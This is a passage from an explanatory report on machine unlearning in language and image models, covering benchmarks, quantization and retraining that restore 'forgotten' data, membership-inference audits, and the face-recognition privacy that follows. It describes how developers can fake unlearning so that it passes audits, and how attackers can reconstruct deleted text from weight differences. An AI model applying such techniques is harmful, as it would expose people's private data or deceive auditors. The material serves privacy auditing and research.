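| Replaying a logged run (Abdullah X) | Exact match to the logged run without the records | Log, saved weights and identical hardware and software | From part of the run to nearly all of it | 2.8 billion weights, further training only |
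| Sharded training (Bourtoule and colleagues) | Exact, if requests don't depend on the models | Shards from the start; few requests | Speed-up of 1.36 to 4.63; accuracy loss from under 2 to 19 points | ResNet-50, an image network |
| Newton step plus noise (Guo and colleagues) | (ε, δ) | Convex error; noise during training | Under a second per removal; about 5 points of accuracy on pictures of places | A linear layer on top of a frozen network |
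| Noisy fine-tuning (Koloskova and colleagues; Dolgova and Stich) | (ε, δ); the block-wise version also needs a correct distance estimate | Remaining data; requests that don't depend on the models | Up to half the passes saved on tiny networks; accuracy collapse on larger ones without blocks | ViT-Tiny, a few million weights |
| Differentially private training (*VaultGemma*) | ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens | Private training from the start; few records per person | Quality about five years behind; more false statements | 1 billion weights from scratch; 6 billion in later training |
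| Separate experts (Shi and colleagues) | Exact for a whole dataset, without the shared router adjustment | Separate training from the start | Slightly lower scores; everyone in the dataset leaves together | 37 billion weights |

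## How well do language models unlearn in experiments?

Most unlearning methods for language models carry no guarantee. A developer can apply them to a finished model with far less computation than retraining, and without having prepared for deletion. This makes them the realistic option for the developer that trained on Dorota's blog, but only experiments can show whether they work.

### What the methods change

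The developer starts with a forget set, such as Dorota's posts, and usually a retain set of other text that the model should still handle well.

Gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the forget set, can raise the error on a passage without limit, so the model may end up producing gibberish. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set to reduce the damage.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced, pushes less hard as a passage becomes less probable. Let r be the passage's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. NPO multiplies the gradient ascent step by

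2r^β / (1 + r^β)

where β is a constant, often 0.1. At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is also 1. Once every token in a 50-token passage has become half as probable, r is 1/2⁵⁰ and the multiplier is about 0.06. The push has almost stopped, whereas gradient ascent would continue at full strength.

Another approach is to train the model to give a different answer, such as "I don't know" or a plausible wrong name.

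Representation misdirection (RMU) works inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called a representation, to the next. RMU picks a layer and trains the model to reduce this error:

‖forget-set representation − random target‖² + α × ‖retain-set representation − original representation‖²

The first term scrambles what later layers receive when the input resembles the forget set. The second term preserves how the model processes other text, and α sets the balance between the two.

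Task arithmetic edits the weights directly. The developer trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set, measures how each weight changed, and moves the original weight in the opposite direction. If a weight rose from 0.50 to 0.58 in the copy, the developer might set it to 0.42 in the original model.

The survey *SoK* classifies gradient ascent, NPO and task arithmetic as attempts at removal, and RMU and "I don't know" training as suppression. However, it finds no theoretical guarantee that gradient ascent achieves removal, and growing evidence that the method often achieves only suppression.

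### TOFU: forgetting invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created *TOFU*, a widely used test in which researchers know exactly where a model learned each fact. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They compare the result with a model trained only on the other authors.

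For each question about a forgotten author, TOFU computes a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

One measure of unlearning divides the average probability a model gives to wrong answers about an author by the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer, with the probabilities adjusted for answer length. The correct answer is reworded because a model may stop producing the sentence it was trained on but still give a high probability to the same fact in other words. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, which suggests that the model still retains the fact. A model that was never trained on information about the author would often have a ratio nearer 1.

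A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the model that was never trained on the authors. The test's p-value is called "forget quality", and *Negative Preference Optimization* treats anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A separate score, "model utility", measures performance on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts.

A high p-value is weak evidence of forgetting when there are few questions. Forgetting two authors involves only 40 questions, so the test reaches significance only if the two sets of ratios differ by about 30 percentage points somewhere in their distributions. With 20 authors and 400 questions, about 10 points is enough. This may partly explain why *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found two authors fairly easy to forget, but found that gradient ascent quickly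 damaged the model when it had to forget 10 or 20.

A method can also score well without removing anything from the model. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 out of 1 for forgetting two authors. Its method trains a second model to retain information about those authors, then subtracts that model's scores for each possible next token from the original model's. The original weights don't change, so they still contain everything they stored about the authors.

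### MUSE: forgetting books and news

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text. One version trains a model with 7 billion weights on BBC news articles and then tries to remove some of them. The other tries to remove the Harry Potter books while keeping what the model learned from a fan website about them.

Three of MUSE's six criteria reflect what the owner of the text might want. The model should not continue passages word for word or answer questions about their content, and membership inference should not reveal that it trained on them. The other three matter to the developer. The model should stay useful, and the method should work for large forget sets and repeated requests.

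A model can fail the membership criterion by forgetting too much as well as too little. A model that was never trained on an article predicts it about as well as it predicts other unfamiliar articles. If an unlearned model predicts the article much worse than that, the difference is a clue that the article was in the training data.

Most of the eight methods in the original study reduced copying and factual recall to some extent, but only one avoided severe leakage of information about whether particular data had been used in training. The methods also often made the model less useful, and they worked poorly when there was a lot of data to remove or when removal requests came one after another.

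*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows the trade-off in later experiments on the Harry Potter version. Its copying score measures how closely the model's continuations matched the books, from 0 to 100. The original model scored 99.8, and one trained without the books scored 14.3. Gradient ascent alone reduced the score to 0, but the model also scored 0 on questions about the fan website, down from 66.9. NPO combined with training on the retain set gave a copying score of 0.4 and a fan-website score of 58.6, so by these measures the model had forgotten the books and was still useful.

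### Rounding the weights

Zhang and colleagues then rounded that model's weights to 4 bits each, and its copying score rose from 0.4 to 66.0.

Developers commonly round a model's weights to save memory, a step called quantization. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8, so the permitted values are 0.1 apart. If unlearning moves another weight from 0.32 to 0.31, rounding turns both numbers into 0.3 and cancels the change. With 8 bits, the permitted values are 0.00625 apart, so the two numbers round to different values.

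Unlearning usually changes a model's weights only slightly because larger changes would damage it. The experiments Zhang and colleagues reviewed used step sizes of 0.00001 or less, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 8B with steps up to 30 times larger.

Across the unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, the model retained 21% of the knowledge it was meant to forget. Rounding its weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%, while rounding to 8 bits had little effect. More sophisticated 4-bit methods preserved the forgetting no better than simple rounding.

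This is strong evidence that the books were still in the weights. Rounding uses no information about the books, so it can't have put their text back into the weights. The model trained without the books scored 13.6 after rounding, slightly less than before.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy that updates the model in larger steps but changes only the parts most involved in producing the forget set. When they added it to NPO, the copying score stayed at 0 after the model's weights were rounded. Before rounding, the fan-website score was 46.1, compared with 57.0 for NPO alone in the same experiment. Adding the remedy to gradient ascent also kept the copying from returning, but the model's score on a general trivia test fell to zero. The results depended heavily on the settings, so a developer would have to test each model separately.

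### Light further training

A little more training can also bring back what a model seemed to have forgotten. This is harder to interpret, because the new training might teach the model the answers.

Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by using unrelated facts in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They trained Llama 3 8B to unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing when the World Health Organization was founded doesn't help date another event, so the retraining could not have supplied the answers to the test questions.

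One experiment tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain set, and training on wrong answers. After retraining, the unlearned models had at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model given the same retraining. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing contributed to this figure, but it can't explain a recovery so close to complete.

Those facts came from the model's main training. Deeb and Roger also tested invented birthdays, added in a short extra round of training. For two of the three methods, accuracy after retraining was less than 35% of the original model's, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Facts added late may therefore be easier to remove than facts from the main training, though one dataset isn't enough to be sure. TOFU and MUSE also add their text in an extra round of training, so they may make unlearning look more effective than it would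 be for Dorota's posts, which were part of the main training.

### Private details

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on personal information. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on news and on emails from the energy company Enron, which a US regulator had made public. They then used each method to unlearn a fifth of the private details in the emails, and measured how often the model revealed them when asked directly, when given a few examples in the prompt, and after light training on 50 examples. The last column shows how well the model still answered questions about the news.

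| Model | Direct question | Examples in prompt | After light training | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Trained without the emails | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 2.9% | 12.7% | 66.1% | 26.5 |
| "I don't know" training | 16.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% | 29.0 |
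| RMU | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

After light further training, the models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO produced nearly as many details as the original model, even though both methods had appeared to work almost perfectly when tested only with direct questions.

The 13.1% for the model trained without the emails is an important baseline because a model can guess some work addresses from a person's name, and Llama may have seen the public Enron emails before the experiment began. Some of the unlearned models, including those from gradient ascent and RMU, went through the 50 examples ten times and the baseline model only three times, but that difference can't easily explain a gap of more than 40 percentage points.

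The unlearning also affected people whose details were not in the forget set. After gradient ascent, the model answered direct questions about them correctly only 0.4% of the time, and light training brought their details back at about the same rate. Chen and colleagues found that a detail outside the forget set became less probable if training on it would have changed the weights in a similar way to training on the forget set. Whether the people had emailed one another made no difference. These results may mean that the model became less likely to answer this kind of question at all, rather than losing particular addresses.

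RMU withstood light training best but left the model poor at answering questions about the news. Chen and colleagues suggest a gentler version that moves the representations in several layers towards those the model had before it trained on the emails, instead of towards a random target. After light training, this model revealed between 30% and 34% of the details. Its news score was 27.7, as good as the original model's. It did clearly better than gradient ascent and NPO, but still revealed more than twice as many details as the baseline.

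### Asking many times

Many unlearning tests check only the model's most probable answer, but chatbots usually choose words partly at random. If a model still gives the right answer 2% of the time, a user who asks 128 times has about a 92% chance of seeing it at least once.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this on TOFU with a version of Llama 3.2 that has 1 billion weights. The table gives the chance that at least one answer reveals the correct fact, with the model's sampling set to high randomness:

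| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 72% | 89% |
| Trained without the authors | 17% | 45% | 62% |
| NPO | 21% | 56% | 75% |
| BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 11% | 37% | 55% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

Leakage rose steeply with the number of sampled answers for most unlearning methods. It barely rose when sampling randomness was low, so leakage depends on the sampling settings as well as the model's weights.

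These figures look worse than they are, because a model that never saw the authors still produced the right fact 62% of the time in 128 attempts. In a similar test on MUSE, one question asked for the new number of bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. A model trained without the article still produced the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 attempts, though someone who didn't already know the answer would have had trouble picking it out from the wrong ones. Comparing NPO's 75% with 62% therefore gives a better measure of remaining influence than comparing it with zero.

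Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, RULE, samples many answers during unlearning, finds those that reveal the facts to be forgotten, and adds them to the forget set for the next round. It nearly eliminated leakage on TOFU without lowering the score on the remaining authors, one of the best results so far for keeping facts out of a model's answers. But the model gave the right answer far less often than one never trained on the forgotten authors, so by the retraining standard RULE suppressed the right answers too much. Low leakage under sampling also doesn't show whether light training would bring the facts back.

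### Training a fresh model on the outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that two models can behave alike but differ in how quickly they learn Korean. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs until the two were almost identical, even on Korean text. When they later trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, because matching the outputs had left some of its knowledge of Korean in the weights.

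The result was different when a model that started with random weights learned to match the same outputs. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Training one model to match another's outputs is called distillation, and here it passed on the behaviour without the hidden ability.

This led to a practical method, in which the developer first applies ordinary unlearning and then distils the resulting model into a fresh one. In some experiments, the new model resisted relearning almost as well as one trained on filtered data. The method also worked for arithmetic, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

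Training a fresh model requires a lot of computation, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

A larger α erases more of the old model, and β sets the amount of noise. At its strongest setting, this method produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% as much computation. That saving is modest, but the developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

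Those models had about 100 million weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues also tested the method on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, by trying to remove knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The method again slowed relearning, but general test scores fell by nearly five points, and other methods offered a similar balance between the two. The researchers suspect the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

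They were removing abilities rather than one person's records. For Dorota, the developer would also have to keep her posts out of the text it used for distillation. If it can find all her posts, it could retrain from scratch without them, which would take somewhat more computation but achieve exact unlearning. The fresh model also copies the unlearned model's probabilities, so if that model still named her disease in 2% of its answers, the copy might too.

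### Public weights and online services

All these failures matter if the developer has published the weights, because anyone can then round them, train them further or sample from them without limit. Rounding is so common that a user might restore Dorota's posts by accident while trying to run the model on a laptop. People who downloaded the model before the unlearning still have the old weights.

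Methods that act only while the model is running, such as altering the user's input or filtering the output, offer little protection against someone who has the weights, because that person can run the model without those methods.

If the developer offers the model only through a website or programming interface, users can't round the weights or train them directly. The main concerns are then that users might recover unlearned material by asking repeatedly or by putting examples in the prompt. The developer can reduce both risks by limiting requests, lowering the randomness of the model's answers or adding a filter.

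But Chen and colleagues point out that some companies let customers train a private version of a model through the interface, which could restore forgotten details without anyone downloading the weights. The developer may also round the weights itself to save money, so it should test unlearning on the rounded version that customers use. A model can pass a test at full precision and fail it at 4 bits.

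## Can anyone check that a record's influence is gone?

Suppose the developer of the language model tells Dorota that it has unlearned her blog. Whether anyone can confirm this depends on what they can see. The developer has the weights, the training data and the logs. If it can afford to, it can also train a second model without her posts and compare the two. An auditor, such as a regulator's technical staff, sees what the developer hands over, which might include a training log and the weights before and after unlearning. Dorota can only ask the chatbot questions and read its answers.

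The developer knows the most, but it has reasons to exaggerate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) that a company that pretends to unlearn saves computing time and avoids making its model worse.

### Testing for one record

The usual check is membership inference. A model tends to predict a text better if it trained on that text, so an auditor can score how well the model predicts one of Dorota's posts. The score means little by itself, because almost any model can predict "Happy New Year to all my readers", and hardly any can predict the name of a rare drug. A likelihood-ratio test therefore works out what score to expect for each post:

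1. The auditor trains many models on similar data. Half of them also train on Dorota's post and then go through the developer's unlearning procedure. The other half never train on it.
2. The auditor scores the post on every model and fits a bell curve to the scores from each half.
3. The auditor scores the post on the developer's real model and compares the heights of the two curves at that score:

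likelihood ratio = height of the "unlearned" curve / height of the "never trained" curve

If unlearning works perfectly, the curves coincide and the ratio is always 1. Suppose instead that the unlearned models score 2.8 on average and the others score 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the real model scores 2.9. The ratio is then about 6, which means this score is about six times as likely if some of the post's influence remains as if none does.

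The auditor may still have to let the model pass. To keep false alarms to 1%, the auditor can flag only scores above about 3.3, and only 30% of the models that retain the influence have scores that high. If half of 200 models retain it, the test flags 30 of those 100 and one of the other 100, so a flagged model has about a 97% chance of retaining the influence. But 169 models pass, and 70 of them retain it. Passing the test lowers the chance that a model retains the influence only from 50% to about 41%.

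Testing more posts helps. If ten of Dorota's posts gave independent results and all of them passed, the chance would fall to about 3%. But the results probably aren't independent, because a method that hides one post from the test is likely to hide the others too.

Many evaluations report an average over the deleted records, which can hide the few that are still exposed. In *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), an averaged test showed less leakage than a record-by-record test in 48 of 54 comparisons on one dataset of small images.

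### The hardest records to forget

The choice of test records can also make unlearning look better than it is. Researchers usually split similar texts at random into those the model trains on and those it never sees. The model predicts many of the unseen texts well too, because they resemble its training data. The test can then barely distinguish the two groups even before unlearning, so its failure to distinguish them afterwards is little evidence that unlearning worked.

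Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, avoid this with an audit called U-LiRA+. They add texts with the wrong label to the training data, such as "I love this movie so much!" labelled as negative. A model is very unlikely to learn that label from other texts, so if it still leans towards the wrong label after unlearning, some of the record's influence remains.

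Researchers trained two language models, with 1.3 billion and 1.4 billion weights, to guess from a comment whether its writer was young or old, or had a high or low income. GPT-4 generated the comments, so the models could not have been trained on them before. The researchers then made the models unlearn 1% of the training data and tested for remaining traces of it, allowing one false alarm in a thousand.

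For gradient ascent on the smaller model, an ordinary likelihood-ratio test detected 21.01% of the records before unlearning and 1.63% afterwards, but U-LiRA+ still detected 17.23% afterwards. The ordinary test therefore made unlearning look more successful than it was. In some tests, U-LiRA+ detected over 70%. Retraining from scratch removed the records thoroughly, but none of the four approximate methods came close.

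Mislabelled texts are a worst case, and one of Dorota's ordinary posts would leave a fainter trace. But a developer that promises deletion to everyone also promises it to people with unusual records, and a six-year diary of a bowel disease may well be unusual.

### Comparing with a retrained model

A membership test can also give the wrong answer when none of a deleted record's influence remains in the model. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) gave small Llama and Qwen models extra training on 1,000 texts, then repeated this training without 200 of them. A sound test should pass the models trained without the 200 texts.

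The researchers measured how well a test could separate the 200 texts from a comparison group. A result of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and results near 0 or 1 mean the test separates the groups almost perfectly. The retrained models got about 0.47 for scientific abstracts. For extracts from books they got 0.12 and 0.26, so both would have failed the test, probably because the comparison group came from a different set of books. When Gulati and Wunder took the comparison books from the same set, the Qwen model's result rose from 0.26 to 0.52.

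They then tested three approximate methods on the Llama model and the abstracts, where the comparison was sound. To pass, a model had to do several things at once:

- Its membership result had to be between 0.45 and 0.55.
- Its predictions of the deleted texts had to move at least half as far as retraining moved them, with little change for the remaining texts.
- Its predictions of other text could become at most 10% worse.

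No setting of any method passed. One method alternates gradient ascent with ordinary training, and four of the seven strengths tested for it gave average membership results close to chance. But these models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen at least twelvefold on the texts they were supposed to keep. Anyone who looked only at the membership results would have missed this damage and concluded that the unlearning had worked.

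Two retrained models also differ from each other, because training is random. In *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, Ribero (2026) describes work at Google in which a test for any difference in outputs flagged safely retrained models as failures. The Google team therefore tested whether an unlearned model was closer to a retrained model than to the original. Retrained models passed this test. Training on random labels was the only approximate method that passed, though Google tested simplified versions of these methods. The test is fairly lenient, since a model only slightly closer to the retrained model than to the original would also pass.

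### Measuring how badly a method fails

Sarmasarkar and colleagues used membership inference to estimate ε, the number in the (ε, δ) guarantee. To audit certified methods, they set aside six batches of 750 pictures. In each run they picked three batches at random, trained a network on them and the other data, and then unlearned those three. A program then examined the network and guessed which three batches they were. There are 20 possible choices, so after perfect unlearning the program should be right about once in 20 runs. If it is right much more often, ε can't be small.

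For noisy fine-tuning, the audit found a lower bound on ε of about 0, which is consistent with that method's certificate. For methods without a certificate, tests on individual pictures gave much higher lower bounds. The bound was 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by ordinary training, and 81.5 for ordinary training on the remaining data alone. Even an ε of 8 permits almost anything, so these methods gave no meaningful guarantee. Yet on a small model trained on Shakespeare, the bound for gradient ascent was only 0.17, so a good result on one dataset may not carry over to another.

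The worst figure, 142.5, came from a method that has a certificate. The method takes a Newton step and adds noise, but its proof requires a convex error, and the network's error wasn't convex. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, tested ten methods on six datasets and also found that curvature-based methods failed to remove the requested data, even with formal certification. A certificate's proof covers only models that meet its assumptions, so an auditor should check those assumptions before running any test.

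A low figure is weaker evidence than a high one. Noisy fine-tuning also scored about 0 when Sarmasarkar and colleagues set its guaranteed ε to 100,000, which is so high that it offers practically no guarantee. Either the method removes far more influence than it guarantees, or the audit fails to detect much of what remains.

Audits have also produced conflicting results. Ye and colleagues found that further training on other data could remove a record's influence, but Google and Sarmasarkar and colleagues found that it failed to. The findings of failure deserve more weight because a sensitive test can detect influence that a cruder one misses.

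All these researchers trained the models themselves. An auditor can learn from their results how well a method usually works, but not whether the developer used it on Dorota's posts.

### Planted markers

People can prepare their own check by planting a marker in their data before a company trains on it. Suppose someone uploads pictures of dogs to a service that trains an image classifier, adds a small 7 to the corner of some of them, and labels those "cat". The model learns to answer "cat" when it sees a dog with a 7. After asking for deletion, the person tests the model on five new pictures of dogs with a 7. If a model that never trained on the marked pictures would answer "cat" 10% of the time, it would give that answer for all five pictures by chance once in 100,000 attempts. Five "cat" answers would therefore be strong evidence that the marked pictures still influence the model.

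If the marker stops working, the person learns less. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMS*, found that approximate unlearning can remove a marker's influence much faster than that of the person's genuine pictures, because the marker and the pictures are separate records. The researchers instead put a faint mark in the genuine pictures, keep the correct labels, and add a training task that makes the model learn the marks.

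In a test on celebrity faces, the checker detected the marks in 95% of the pictures before sharded unlearning and 3% afterwards. With an older kind of marker, the detection rate was 93% both before and after, because the deletion request covered genuine pictures and the marker was in other pictures. The new method made training take about 40% longer than training without markers.

The company has to cooperate, since it runs the extra training task. Wang and colleagues assume that the company trains honestly and might cheat only when someone asks for deletion. They acknowledge that a company could target only the marks and keep the rest of the picture's influence. None of this helps Dorota, who wrote her blog without markers.

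### A provider that cheats

A dishonest company can satisfy an auditor even with a truthful training log. Suppose the model is again the average of 2, 4, 6 and 12, and the person who gave 12 leaves. Honest retraining gives 4. But the company could fill the gap with the closest remaining value and count the 6 twice:

(2 + 4 + 6 + 6) / 4 = 4.5

The result, 4.5, is higher than it should be because of the person who left, even though the sum includes only numbers from people who stayed. An auditor who repeats the sum will get the same result.

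Zhang and colleagues do the same with neural networks. Whenever a training batch would have included a deleted record, their method substitutes the most similar remaining record from the same category. The company actually carries out the logged steps, so an auditor finds no error, whereas with a forged log the auditor may notice that the steps don't quite lead to the weights. Their method also passes checks based on planted markers.

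The trick preserves only the influence that other people's records could also produce, so it works poorly for a record unlike any other. It also depends on the company choosing which records go into each batch, and an auditor could take away most of that freedom by setting the random order of the records.

If the auditor sees only outputs, cheating is much easier. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, faked unlearning in image classifiers in two ways. They faked the removal of a whole category by retraining only the final part of the network, which turns its internal representation into an answer. They faked the removal of individual pictures by leaving the network unchanged and adding software that recognises those pictures and returns the kind of answer an unfamiliar picture would get. Output-based checks accepted the fakes about 97% of the time,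 although the internal computation that held the original knowledge was unchanged.

The second fake recognises only exact copies, so a person might expose it by cropping the picture slightly. A more careful cheat could make it recognise cropped copies too.

Zhou and colleagues instead test whether unlearning changed the network's internal representations of the deleted pictures more than those of similar pictures that should remain. They run both sets through the original and unlearned models and compare the results. The check rejected over 99% of faked unlearning, and it was right in roughly 95% to 99% of cases across honest and faked unlearning together. The auditor must be able to run both models and read their internal states, but does not need their weights.

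This shows that something changed inside the model, but not that the record's influence is gone. RMU also changes representations, yet light retraining restored most of the knowledge it had hidden.

### Proving what the computer did

An auditor can ask for proof of how the developer produced the model instead of testing the finished model. Thudi and colleagues consider claims about this process the only auditable claims about unlearning.

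*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2025) treats checking for unlearning as a cryptography problem. The developer first proves that it trained the model on a particular dataset, and after a deletion request proves that it carried out the unlearning correctly.

A hash function gives each file a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Once a developer publishes the fingerprints of its dataset and weights, it can't swap either without causing a mismatch. If each new fingerprint also covers the previous one, they form a chain, and the developer can't rewrite its history of deletions undetected.

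The other is a SNARK, a short mathematical proof that running a certain program on the data with one fingerprint produced the weights with another. Anyone can check it quickly, and the developer doesn't have to reveal the data. But producing the proof takes far more computation than running the program, which is a serious problem when the program trains a large language model.

Trusted hardware needs much less extra computation. Zhang and colleagues describe a scheme that uses SGX, a feature of some Intel processors. The processor runs the unlearning program in a protected area of memory, designed so that the computer's owner cannot read or alter it, then signs a statement of what it ran. Anyone who relies on the signature must trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way into the protected area.

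If the developer proves that it retrained from scratch on a dataset without Dorota's posts, that is very strong evidence that the resulting model is free of their influence. A proof that it ran gradient ascent on her posts can be just as valid, but that method often leaves influence behind. The substitution trick can also still work, unless the program covered by the proof fixes the order of the records.

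A proof about one computation also can't rule out other copies. The developer may still have her posts in a backup or the old weights on another server. The drug company that received her genotype file might prove that it retrained one risk model without her data and keep using a second model it never mentioned. Copies inside the dataset can also be missed, because a site that reposted her blog with its own header produced files with different fingerprints.

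The developer must also use the same model that its proof covers. Zhang and colleagues assume that someone can verify this, since otherwise a company could prove one model clean and offer customers another. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines similar gaps between assumptions and practice in cryptographic audits of models for properties such as accuracy and fairness.

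### When checking reveals the record

The more closely people can compare a model before and after deletion, the more they may learn about what the developer deleted. As with the published averages of a genetic study, anyone who knows that four people had a mean of 6 and that the three who stayed had a mean of 4 can recover the missing value:

4 × 6 − 3 × 4 = 12

Language models can leak in a similar way. Du and colleagues tested an attacker who sees only how well the old and new versions predict a text. A deleted text usually becomes harder to predict, while predictions of a text that neither version trained on change little. In one test with 64 texts, where the developer had retrained from scratch, the attacker could correctly identify about 27 deleted texts for each mistake. By the same measure, the attack did less well against the approximate methods, which delete less thoroughly than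 retraining.

An attacker who has the weights from before and after unlearning may be able to recover the deleted text. The attacker starts with a random candidate, calculates how unlearning it would have changed the weights, and adjusts the candidate until the calculated change matches the direction of the real one. After gradient ascent on a single text, Du and colleagues recovered about 81% of its words from the larger of their two models and about 40% from the smaller. If the developer had published its weights, anyone who had kept the old version could try this on Dorota's posts.

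Deleting many people's records together gives some protection, because comparing the averages then reveals only the total of the missing values. Deleted records are also harder to pick out when they make up a small share of a large collection. Gulati and Wunder found that comparing two versions ranked deleted texts above remaining ones almost perfectly. But they estimate that if there were 100 remaining texts for every deleted one, only 37% to 79% of the texts their two best tests flagged would have been deleted.

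Audits can also expose people who never asked for deletion. Suppose a company does only 90% of the required update, so the average drops from 6 to 4.2 instead of 4. To detect this, an auditor must be able to measure the average to within 0.2. The same precision lets an auditor who suspects that a particular person's 6 is among the remaining values check, because without it the average would be 3.

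*Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) proves a general version of this for models with a convex error. An auditor who relies only on a model's outputs can't reliably catch incomplete unlearning without also learning something about whose records remain. The leak is greatest for people whose records affect the model much as the deleted ones did, such as other patients with Dorota's disease. Experiments on non-convex models showed the same tension. Unlearning itself can also put these people's privacy at risk. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) reports that most approximate methods don't adequately protect both the deleted and the remaining records.

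### Evidence for the user, hidden from everyone else

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, try to give the person evidence of deletion without giving it to attackers. For each text, the developer compares the original and the unlearned model:

gap = average of (log probability in the original model − log probability in the unlearned model)

The average is over the tokens in the text. If the original model gives every token a probability of 0.5 and the unlearned model gives it 0.05, the gap is about 2.3. The developer can show that the gap is large for the deleted texts and close to zero for the others. But such strong forgetting can also let an attacker infer that there was something to delete.

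The researchers tested eleven methods on TOFU's invented authors. None met all four requirements, which were to provide this evidence, resist attackers, make the model forget the chosen authors, and preserve its knowledge of the rest. NPO failed only the last, while gradient ascent alone didn't even produce a clear gap.

The remedy has two stages. If the gap is unclear, the first stage trains the unlearned model further until the gap is about 6 for deleted texts, which makes each token about 400 times less probable, while keeping it near zero for other texts. In the second, when a user asks a question, the original model drafts an answer and the system measures the draft's gap. If the gap is too large, the system rejects the draft, blocks the content words it used, and tries again.

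With this remedy, all eleven methods matched a retrained model on evidence and on resistance to attackers, and came close to it on forgetting. Nine of them also preserved knowledge of the other authors better than before, though not as well as the retrained model.

However, the original model writes the answers, and its weights still contain everything it learned from the deleted texts, so the system is an output filter. The gap is real, but it is a property of a second model that the developer trained specifically to produce it. A developer could use this system to keep Dorota's disease out of its chatbot's answers, but could not truthfully present the gap as proof that it had removed her posts' influence from the model that writes them.

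### What each checker can conclude

| Checker | Access | Strongest justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Dorota | Outputs only | If the model recites a long passage of her blog, her text is still in it. If it doesn't, she has learned little. |
| A person who planted markers before training | Outputs only | If the marker still works, the marked records still influence the model. If it has stopped working, the genuine records may still do so. |
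| Auditor | Outputs, plus many models trained for comparison | A flagged record very probably still has influence. A record that passes may have some too. |
| Auditor | Internal states of the original and unlearned models | The model's processing of the deleted records changed more than its processing of similar ones. |
| Auditor | Training log, data and weights, or a cryptographic or hardware proof | The stated program produced these weights from the stated data. If the program was retraining in an order that the developer didn't choose, this model is free of the records left out, but other copies and models may exist. |
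| Developer | Everything, including the ability to retrain | It can know that a retrained model never used the records it found and removed. Others need evidence from the training process to confirm this. |

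## What happens when faces, voices and genomes have trained a model?

The gym's software supplier trained a face recognition model on Dorota's photograph, and the drug company trained a disease-risk model on her genotype file. She can't change her face or her genome, and nobody can simply remove her data from a trained model. How much this should worry her depends on what such models retain.

### Faces

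Training makes a face recognition model give similar templates for different pictures of the same person, but only for people in the training data. The model may therefore produce more consistent templates for those people than for other people, and a tester can look for this difference.

Suppose a template is a direction, and the similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their templates. The cosine is 1 when the directions are identical and shrinks as they move apart. If the templates of three pictures of Dorota point to 0°, 10° and 20°, the average similarity between pairs is 0.97. If those of three pictures of a stranger point to 0°, 30° and 60°, the average is 0.74. Dorota's higher average suggests that the model was trained on pictures of her. The tester needs a few pictures of her and the templates the model computes from them, but not the model's weights.

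Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, trained 180 models to find out how strong this signal is. They combined four measures of this kind and calculated how often a random person from the training data would score higher than a random person from outside it. A result of 0.5 is a coin toss. After the longest training, the results were:

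| People in the training data | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 to 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.68 to 0.80 |

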